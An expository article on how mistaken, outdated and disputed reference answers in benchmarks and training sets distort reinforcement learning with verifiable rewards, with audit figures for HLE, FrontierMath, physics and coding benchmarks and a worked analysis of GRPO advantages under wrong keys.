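# When the answer key is wrong: training language models against mistaken, outdated and disputed reference answers

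## How answer keys become rewards, and three ways a key can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model answers a question, and a program compares its answer with a stored one, called the answer key or reference answer. Training then makes matching answers more likely. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no reward, and training can make it less likely to give the correct answer again.

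Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 hard questions from experts in many fields, contains such a key. In one question, an observer sees four distant stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, in another frame of reference, sees stars 1 and 2 separated by 90 degrees and star 3 separated from each of them by 135 degrees. The task is to find $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle the second observer sees between stars $i$ and $j$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, answered $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. The key was $-\sqrt{2}$, about −1.41, so the grader marked the model wrong.

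The key gives a negative ratio, which no arrangement of stars can produce. A cosine never exceeds 1, so neither $1-\cos\theta_{14}$ nor $1-\cos\theta_{34}$ can be negative. The correct value follows from special relativity, in which a change of observer multiplies each $1-\cos\theta_{ij}$ by one factor for star $i$ and another for star $j$. The products $(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})$ and $(1-\cos\theta_{12})(1-\cos\theta_{34})$ each contain every star once, so they pick up the same factors. Since they were equal for the first observer, they are also equal for the second. The ratio in the question is therefore $(1-\cos\theta_{12})/(1-\cos\theta_{23})$, which is $1/(1+\sqrt{2}/2)$, or $2-\sqrt{2}$.

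The case comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists re-examined questions that the model had apparently failed. They reviewed this one because the grader had rejected all five of the model's attempts. The reviewer found that the key's author had the correct algebraic expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

### The training loop

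A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Training adjusts these numbers, and in RLVR it does so by repeating a simple cycle. The trainer picks a question that has an answer key and has the model answer it several times. Each complete answer is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model draws every token at random according to its probabilities, so one may reach the right result while another makes a mistake along the way. A verifier compares each rollout's final answer with the key and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning usually receives no reward of its own.

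*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It divides verifiers by what a response has to match. Answer checkers extract a final answer and test whether it equals the stored one, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance a program against a suite of tests, and the test suite serves as the answer key. Model-based verifiers are language models that read the response alongside the reference and judge it.

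The rewards still have to become changes in the parameters. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores every rollout against the others for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for the question and $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. The mean is the average of the $G$ rewards, and std is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more probable in their context, and a negative one makes them less probable. GRPO also limits how strongly a single update can act on any one token. If all $G$ rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

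Real runs repeat the cycle over thousands of questions. For example, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled 16 rollouts per question and went through most of their datasets three times. They write the reward as $R(\tau_i,a)$, where $\tau_i$ is the rollout and $a$ is the key, so the correct answer affects the reward only through $a$. The key determines the reward of each rollout, and that reward also affects the advantages of all the other rollouts through the mean and the standard deviation.

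### Key errors and grader errors

A correct answer can also earn 0 when the key is right. In one problem from PHYBench, a set of physics problems of up to Olympiad difficulty, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight $P$ rests on top, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the key is $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the second. But PHYBench's verifier gave the model's answer a score of zero, because it represents each expression as a tree of symbols and measures how much editing would turn one tree into the other.

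The rope problem illustrates a grader error, in which the key is correct but the verifier rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. A key error is a fault in the question or its stored answer, as with the four stars. Both examples produce a reward of 0, so a trainer who looks only at rewards cannot tell the two errors apart. They need very different repairs, however. A better comparison program fixes the rope problem and every other problem where the algebra merely looks different, while fixing the star question requires someone who can do the relativity.

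Zhu and Kang similarly regard verifier errors as often fixable engineering issues and large numbers of wrong keys as the persistent bottleneck. This may slightly understate the problem with verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key. Replacing a rigid program with a language model removes some grader errors but introduces others. Gupta and Joshi also cite judge models that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

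Faults in the question count as key errors because a faulty question may have no correct answer. One question in PRISM-Physics, another benchmark in the physics audit, has three options for an electron's time of flight (330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds) but includes no timing or distance data. The key is 33. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information did not determine an answer, and was marked wrong. An incomplete key is also a key error. Zhu and Kang found mathematics problems with several valid answers where the key listed only one.

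Distinguishing faults in the question or key from faults in the grading takes judgement. Ansari and colleagues gave the first kind precedence, but reviewers still disagreed on 56 of the 196 cases that two people examined. In 34 of those 56, one reviewer blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader.

### Mistaken, stale and contested keys

A mistaken key, such as the star key, was wrong from the day someone wrote it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another in *HLE-Verified*, their own correction of HLE. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens. The target model accepts each token with probability $\min(1, P_{\text{target}}/P_{\text{draft}})$, where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models assign to that token. The question was how often the target accepts when the same model plays both roles.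 The two probabilities are then equal, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can round the two computations slightly differently and its author mistook this hardware effect for a property of the algorithm.

Models and scripts can also produce mistaken keys. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes. To make its keys, GPT-3.5 matched patients to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the notes, and scripts calculated the results. A model trained on these keys therefore partly learns to agree with GPT-4. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) lists ways this process can fail, including a score that does not suit the patient, a misread value, and a script that departs from the published rule.

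A stale key contains an answer that used to be correct. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites SelfAware, a 2023 dataset that lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. A model with up-to-date knowledge therefore loses the point, while one with older knowledge gets it. Checking the original author's work would not reveal the problem, because the reasoning contained no mistake.

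A key is contested when competent experts disagree about the answer. One example is graded exercise therapy, a programme of gradually increasing activity, for people with ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). The British institute NICE discourages the therapy in its guideline, but a report by the German institute IQWiG conflicts with that advice. *ARCagent* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for clinicians, uses the therapy as a test case because of this conflict. Whichever position a dataset stores as the one right answer, it will penalise a model that gives the other.

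Experts can disagree even when they read the same evidence. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) reports that five medical experts judged the same five claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of feedback to improve the task.

### What "the model knows better" can mean

In the star question, "the model knew better than the key" could reasonably mean that the model reliably gives the right answer, can support it with a derivation, a calculation or a source, and convinces experts who examine the question for themselves. This definition is useful to people who run training because they can check whether a model meets it.

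Reliability is the easiest of these to measure, and it distinguishes knowledge from luck. On the HLE physics questions that passed expert review, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right answer at least once in four attempts on 91% of questions, but its average over the attempts was 79%, so it answered some questions correctly only some of the time. A model can also be consistently wrong. On one HLE question about vacuum diagrams in quantum field theory, the model correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it reported the sum of their reciprocals when the question had asked for the sum of the factors themselves.

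Supporting an answer matters because it lets other people look for mistakes in the support. In the star example, one remark about the sign is enough to show that the key is wrong. Most disputes are harder to settle, and knowing who gave each answer can sway the judge. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a way to settle disagreements between a fact-checking model and SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with evidence. Experts first checked whether the dataset's evidence supported its verdict. For the remaining cases, they judged whether the dataset's explanation or the model's was better supported, without knowing which was which.

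In a stricter test by Ye and colleagues, physicians computed the score from the patient's notes themselves in most cases, and they saw neither the original key nor the model's proposed replacement. The replacements came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and a tool for running code, and Ye and colleagues kept only answers on which at least four out of five runs agreed. Across 50 cases of strong disagreement, the physicians' answers matched the replacement 74% of the time and the original key 20% of the time. The model did clearly better than the original key, though the sample was small and each case had one physician. But even with consistent answers and good tools, on a benchmark with many bad keys, the model was still wrong in about a quarter of the disputes.

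So when a model disagrees with the key, that is a reason to check the key, and how strong a reason depends on the model. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, averaged only 39% without tools on the same reviewed HLE physics questions. When a model like that contradicts a key, the model is probably the one that is wrong. Even when the key is faulty, the model's answer may also be wrong. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the HLE items whose question or key they had corrected, and the best model, GPT-5.2, answered 52% correctly.

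### A wrong key in a test and a wrong key in training

A wrong answer key in a test makes the model's score too low, or too high if the model shares the mistake, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Anyone who has kept the model's answers can correct the key and grade them again.

The effects of a wrong key are harder to undo in training. Suppose that some rollouts for the star question end in $2-\sqrt{2}$ and others repeat the author's arithmetic error and end in $-\sqrt{2}$. The correct rollouts receive 0, which is below the group's average, so their advantage is negative. The update makes their tokens less probable, including those of the correct relativity reasoning, and strengthens the rollouts with the arithmetic error. Correcting the key afterwards does not change the parameters, so the trainer has to go back to an earlier copy of the model or train further. Ansari and colleagues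 warn that optimising for scores on flawed benchmarks risks reinforcing incorrect behaviour and penalising correct reasoning.

Ye and colleagues measured both effects with keys from a single source, MedCalc-Bench. When they tested frontier models against the original keys, the scores understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. In a training experiment where only the source of the reward differed, the model trained on recomputed keys scored 13.5 points higher on cases with physicians' answers than the model trained on the originals (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6). The recomputed keys also contained errors, so perfect keys might have widened the gap.

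In practice, developers also use benchmark labels as training rewards. MedCalc-Bench has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions, and the same pipeline produced the keys for both. A model that learned the pipeline's mistakes in training could therefore earn marks for repeating them on the original test. The loss of accuracy would show up only when the model was graded against an independent set of answers, such as the physicians'.

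## How many answer keys are wrong

Researchers who re-checked well-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 found faults in from 13% to 60% of the questions. These figures count faulty questions as well as wrong answers. They vary partly because some benchmarks have more faults than others, and partly because the researchers counted differently. Some examined every question and others only the ones a model had failed, and they used different criteria for what makes a key wrong.

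### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It estimated that 29% of them, give or take 3.7 percentage points, had answers that conflict directly with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis. One question is how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse reads the American pharmacy standard behind that answer as setting the one-hour limit for vials only and requiring pharmacists to use an ampoule immediately, and an independent expert agreed.

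The benchmark's creators then ran their own check, reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They estimated the rate of expert disagreement on biology, chemistry and health questions at about 18%. On the same questions, the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. So a good part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts must object.

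A key that draws a single objection may also be disputed rather than clearly wrong. One HLE question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the key is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid rather than a gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A very literal reader could still defend the key.

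Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 HLE items. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain because the experts could not agree or the answer depended on assumptions or sources they could not settle. Many of the revised items were changed only to fix the rationale, the worked explanation stored beside the answer, so the revision rate of 46% does not give the share of wrong keys. A faulty rationale doesn't affect a score or a reward, since the verifier compares final answers.

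Their test results allow a better estimate. After the revision, GPT-5.2 scored 38.0 points higher on the items whose question or answer had changed, and 9.95 points higher on the text-only set as a whole. If the score on the unchanged items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.0 of the set, or 26%. Four of the other models also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. The share with a wrong reference answer must be smaller, because some revisions only repaired garbled notation in the question, though the uncertain items probably include more wrong reference answers.

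Physics seems to have a higher error rate than the average. Ansari and colleagues started with HLE's 202 text-only physics questions. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of them on every attempt, and reviewers traced 86 of those failures to the question or the key. That is 43% of the 202, and the share could be higher because nobody reviewed the questions the model had passed.

### Mathematics and physics beyond HLE

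FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, stated on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It planned a thorough human review before changing anything. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, or 42% in total. Faults were no more common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) than in the rest (128 of 300). Epoch AI does not separate wrong answers from unclear questions, so the share of wrong answers could be well below 42%.

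Ansari and colleagues had specialists read every question they selected from two expert-written physics benchmarks, regardless of how the model had answered. The specialists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 from CritPt, which covers research physics more broadly. One CritPt question asks for the energy of a magnetic model without saying whether its interactions use Pauli matrices or spin operators. Both conventions are common, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

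A model can sometimes answer correctly despite gaps like this. Working from the original CritPt texts, GPT-5.6-Sol reached the reviewers' own answer at least once in four attempts on 49 of the 56 questions. It missed only seven, so it must have succeeded on at least 14 of the 21 faulty ones, presumably by choosing the same convention as the reviewer. The official CritPt answers are not public, so the 21 include only faults in the questions, and any wrong answers would be additional faults.

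Three other benchmarks in the same audit draw on existing exercises and exams. Reviewers examined 152 of their questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. They attributed four of these failures to the model, 57 to errors in the answer key, and 91 to grader errors like the one in the rope problem.

Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, has had an extensive clean-up that left its answers unchecked. In the clean-up, described in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician read every problem statement twice, edited 647 (14.6%), in some cases only to fix the typesetting, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with a stored answer. The tagged problems ask for a proof or an estimate, involve a picture, or are unusable. For 28 of the 61 picture problems, GPT-5 asked for the missing information,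 and one of the two judge models marked all 28 replies wrong.

Mathematicians found the wrong answers by accident, while checking which of the two judge models was right about GPT-5's answers. They examined a sample of 100 of the 338 disagreements between the judges. In 14 cases the dataset itself was at fault, and in 11 of those the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists $(2,1)$, $(3,1)$ and their reversals, but it omits $(9,2)$, which works because $9\cdot2-1=17$ divides $9^2+2^2=85$.

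If the remaining disagreements resemble the sample, about 37 of the 4,181 untagged problems have bad reference answers, or slightly under 1%. The true number is probably higher, because the sample includes only disagreements and so misses cases where both judges follow a wrong key.

### Test suites for code

In coding benchmarks, each task's answer key is a test suite, and two OpenAI audits found faults in a large share of these suites. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug description and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. The tasks had already passed one round of quality control, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and OpenAI kept the 500 best specified.

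OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the second review. It focused on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required an implementation detail that the description didn't mention. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name crashes before any test runs. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

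OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sets out the procedure. An automatic filter first read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

- AI agents with access to the code ran the tests, read the surrounding files and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher then made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks.
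- Five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the original fix before they could consult the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. This route found 249.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these faults favour the model. Low-coverage tests let an incomplete fix pass, so using them as the answer key in training would reward unfinished work. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

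### What the percentages are percentages of

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified refers only to the 138 tasks that engineers audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. They found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, because they did not examine the other 362 tasks.

The same conversion changes the figures for most of the audits. In the table, "examined" means that people, or agents under human supervision, reviewed the question itself. For SWE-Bench Pro, this excludes the 445 tasks that only the filter checked.

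| Benchmark | Questions | Examined | Faulty question or key | Share of those examined | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 350 | 147 | 42% | 42% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | 38% | 30% |
| HLE, text-only physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 88% | 43% |
| PRISM-Physics (sample) | 100 | 74 | 26 | 35% | 26% |
| UGPhysics (sample) | 100 | 22 | 18 | 82% | 18% |
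| PHYBench (with public solutions) | 100 | 56 | 13 | 23% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 | 200–249 | 70–87% | 27–34% |

UGPhysics and PHYBench are far apart in the fifth column, at 82% and 23%, but much closer in the last, at 18% and 13%. PHYBench's figure in the fifth column is low because its rigid verifier rejected many right answers. These grader errors made up 40 of the 56 cases under review, which reduced the share that were key errors.

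How far a result generalizes also depends on how the questions were chosen. Ansari and colleagues drew their 100 UGPhysics questions at random from 5,520, so their result applies to the full set, but the sample is small. The 18 faults they found are compatible with a rate between about 12% and 27%. The 100 PHYBench questions are the ones, out of 500, with public solutions, and the fault rate in the rest could be higher or lower.

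### Why wrong keys fill up a strong model's failures

Even a low rate of wrong keys can account for most of what a strong model appears to get wrong. Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, and let $a$ be the share of the remaining questions that the model solves. The model fails a share $(1-e)(1-a)$ of all questions through its own mistakes. Assume that it also fails every question with a wrong key, because it either gives the right answer, which doesn't match, or some other wrong one. Then

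$$\text{wrong-key share of failures}=\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, so $e$ is 5%. A model that solves 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys fails 190 of them. If it also fails the 50 with wrong keys, it has 240 failures, 21% of them due to wrong keys. At 95% accuracy, the model fails an average of 47.5 questions with correct keys, and the share due to wrong keys rises to 51%. At 99%, it fails an average of 9.5, and the share is 84%. The share rises because the model makes fewer mistakes while the number of wrong keys stays the same.

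A weak model that solves 40% of the sound questions fails 570 of them, so by the same formula wrong keys cause just 8% of its failures. Someone reviewing those failures by hand would spend nearly all their time on the model's own mistakes. The same keys can therefore look acceptable when a team first builds a dataset, then cause most of the remaining failures two model generations later.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that every wrong key produces a failure. If the model matches a share $m$ of the wrong keys, $e(1-m)$ replaces $e$ in both the numerator and the denominator. With 5% wrong keys, 95% accuracy and $m$ at 30%, the share of failures caused by wrong keys drops from 51% to 42%.

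### Selecting questions that models fail

Choosing questions for their difficulty concentrates wrong keys in the same way, before anyone has trained or tested a model on them. HLE is a clear case, because Phan and colleagues sent a question to human review only if existing models had failed it. They logged more than 70,000 submission attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 questions had wrong keys and that the models failed all 3,500 of these. They would then make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that survived. The calculation is rough, since contributors could try several versions of one question and a model can match a wrong key by luck. But it shows how the high error rates could arise even if contributors were careful and right 95% of the time.

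The human review that followed was weak at catching this kind of error, because reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to find questions that models could not answer, arguing that it produced trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers.

The same thing can happen to a training set. Trainers have good reason to seek questions their model does not yet solve, since a question that every rollout gets right produces no update. But if a model solves 95% of the sound questions in a pool where 5% of the keys are wrong, and the trainer keeps only the questions the model fails, about half of the resulting set has wrong keys.

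### What an audit of failures misses

Most of these audits started from questions that a model had failed. This saves a lot of expert time, but it misses a wrong key whenever the model's answer matches it. The model may have made the same mistake as the question's author, picked the same option by chance, or been trained on data that included the answer.

The reviewers of CMT-Benchmark read all 50 questions and found 30 faulty, so their results show how many errors an audit can miss if it checks only the questions a model gets wrong. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the key at least once in four attempts on 36 questions. An audit of only the other 14 would have missed at least 16 of the faulty questions. Some of those 16 may have lacked an assumption that the model filled in as the author intended, so the key was still usable. On the rest, the model matched a wrong key.

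Models also pass broken tasks in coding benchmarks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures among 731 tasks. With 200 to 249 broken tasks, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them, and possibly more than 100. It passed some because the tests were lenient, and probably some of the others from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of these, a Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. The model's reasoning included the recollection that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

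Auditing only the questions a model fails can also inflate its corrected score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 60% of the questions with correct keys and matches a quarter of the wrong keys. It gets credit for 360 questions with correct keys and 100 with wrong ones. An audit of its failures finds the other 300 questions with wrong keys and drops them, which leaves 460 passes out of 700, or 66%. An audit of every question would drop all 400 and give the true score of 60%.

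Ansari and colleagues dropped faulty questions in this one-sided way for HLE and the three sets drawn from exercises and exams. They point out that the model had often solved a dropped question correctly despite the wrong key. This reasonably answers the worry that they were simply removing questions the model couldn't solve, but it doesn't address answers that matched the key by luck among the questions they kept. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence for their main conclusion, because its reviewers checked every question and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61% to 87%, which suggests that one-sided dropping accounts for little of the improvement elsewhere.

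Reviewers can also favour the model. In the audits of failures, the physicists saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review next to the key. In 19 of the 56 cases where two of them disagreed, one blamed the question or key, the other blamed the model, and a third reviewer had to decide. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which makes that kind of influence less likely.

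Auditors can fix much of the blind spot cheaply by checking a random sample of the questions that the model passed. Let $f$ be the share of questions that it failed, and let $p_f$ and $p_s$ be the error rates that reviewers find among the failures and the successes. The overall rate is

$$e=f\,p_f+(1-f)\,p_s$$

For SWE-bench Verified, if the failures are the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, the first term is the 16.4% given earlier. The second is 0.724 times the share of consistently solved tasks that also have bad tests, which is unknown. The total would be 20% if that share were 5%, and just under 24% if it were 10%.

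### From benchmarks to training sets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test sets, and training sets could be better or worse. Where the same process produced both, as with MedCalc-Bench, there is little reason to expect the training set to have fewer wrong answers. BIRD, a set of database questions that researchers have used for training, also has wrong reference queries. According to OpenAI, many coding tasks are broken because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, after long discussions that the task description leaves out. Training tasks built from the history of open-source projects will have the same mismatch between tests and description.

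The HLE and FrontierMath rates are probably a poor guide to an ordinary training set of exercises and contest problems, because experts wrote those questions to be as hard as possible. UGPhysics and PHYBench, at 18% and 13%, are more similar to such a training set. But their rates differ enough from the 26% for PRISM-Physics that a trainer cannot safely assume a rate measured on someone else's data applies to their own.

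With moderate effort, a trainer can estimate the error rate directly by drawing questions at random, without regard to what any model answered, and having people solve them before they see the key. With 200 questions and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate will usually fall between 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to distinguish a set with a few wrong keys from one where a quarter are wrong. The sample has to come from the questions that remain after any filtering for difficulty, because filtering can raise the error rate several times over.

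## What a wrong key does to a training update

The harm from a wrong key depends on the answers the model gives to that question. The same key can have no effect on one model and steadily push another toward the wrong answer, because of how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

### One question and 16 rollouts

Suppose a question's true answer is 12, but the key mistakenly lists 14. The trainer samples 16 rollouts and computes their advantages with the GRPO formula. If all 16 rollouts end in 12, every reward is 0, so every advantage is also 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, even though all its answers were correct.

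Now suppose one of the 16 rollouts makes the same mistake as the key's author and answers 14. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0625\times0.9375}$, or 0.242. The faulty rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.0625)/0.242$, or +3.87, while each of the 15 correct rollouts gets $(0-0.0625)/0.242$, or −0.26. With a correct key, these advantages would have the opposite signs.

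Tokens that all 16 rollouts share, such as an identical first line, receive +3.87 once and −0.26 fifteen times. If the rollouts are equally long, these cancel out. The update therefore acts mainly where the rollouts diverge, and there it makes the slip more likely.

If eight rollouts end in 14, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for each match and −1 for each of the others. Each match now gets a weaker push, but the positive advantages add up to 8 instead of 3.87, so the whole update is about twice as strong.

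| Rollouts that match the wrong key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout | Match, without dividing | Other, without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The last two columns give the advantages without division by the standard deviation, which a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out. A single match then gets +0.94 and the other rollouts −0.06. The match still outweighs each correct rollout by 15 to 1, but the question counts for less relative to others. Its positive advantages total less than a quarter of those for a question with eight matches, compared with almost half when the division is included. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) calls the extra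 weight that the division gives to questions with nearly uniform rewards a difficulty bias. When keys are wrong, this bias gives extra weight to the worst cases for a strong model, because a question it answers correctly 15 times out of 16, with its one wrong answer matching the key, has the same rewards as a correctly keyed question it almost never solves.

The verifier also gives 0 to wrong answers other than 14. If five of the 15 unrewarded rollouts had ended in 9, they would have received the same −0.26 as the correct ones.

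### Active and inactive wrong keys

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key inactive if the model has no chance of producing its answer, and active if it has some chance. Taken literally, this makes nearly every wrong key active, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to any string. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer turns up among the rollouts.

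An answer with a probability of 1% appears at least once in a group of 16 rollouts with probability $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. Over three passes through the dataset, the chance is 38% if the answer's probability stays at 1%. But each match with the key makes the next one more likely. If reinforcement raises the answer's probability to 2%, its chance of appearing in a group rises to 28%. At 5%, it appears in more than half of all groups.

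Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for this kind of growth. They treat each question separately and replace the sampled rollouts with exact averages. In the simplest case, with one rewarded answer and one unrewarded answer,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\eta\,[u(1-u)]^{3/2}$$

where $u$ is the probability of the rewarded answer, $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. They had correct answers in mind, but the equation applies equally to a wrong key, since GRPO uses only the rewards. It gives growth 127 times slower at 1% than at 50%. An answer that climbs from 1% to 50% spends about three-quarters of that time below 10%, and one that starts at exactly zero never appears.

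Updates from a single question will therefore seldom make a rare wrong answer common, at least in a run that visits each question three times. A wrong answer is a more serious problem if the model gives it 20% or 30% of the time at the start of training, or if updates from other questions also reinforce it.

Whether a wrong key is active depends on both the kind of error and the model. A garbled formula is almost certain to be inactive. A natural slip in arithmetic is often active, as are most wrong keys to multiple-choice questions. In the PRISM-Physics question with missing data and three options, a model that guesses will match the key a third of the time. The same key can be active for a weak model and inactive for a stronger one that no longer makes the mistake. A handful of attempts isn't enough to tell whether a key is active. GPT-5.6-Sol missed the key to the star question in all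 five attempts, but a model with a 10% chance of matching it on each attempt would also miss all five 59% of the time.

An inactive wrong key wastes 16 rollouts and a question the model could have learned from. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, drops every group in which all the rewards are equal, as Gupta and Joshi explain in their survey. This avoids wasting updates on inactive keys, but a wrong key still gets through the filter when only some rollouts match it, which is when it does harm.

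Zhu and Kang produced an extreme case of active keys by training a model with its own wrong answers as the keys. The average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the model already tended to make the mistakes that now earned rewards. They call this a confirmation bias loop. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run with wrong keys was going better.

### Random reward errors

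Most theory about faulty rewards assumes that errors strike at random. It uses two rates. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that a wrong answer earns 1, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that a right answer earns 0. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the key marks 10% of wrong answers right ($\rho^+$) and 20% of right answers wrong ($\rho^-$), right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, a difference $J$ of 0.7. GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so the model can learn only from this difference. Gupta and Joshi note that $J$ scales the expected learning signal exactly if advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

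Rad and colleagues predict three regimes:

- When $J$ is above 0, the model moves towards right answers, more slowly as $J$ shrinks. By their estimate, training with $J$ at 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.
- When $J$ is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and the model drifts without direction.
- When $J$ is below 0, wrong answers earn more, and training makes them more common until they take over.

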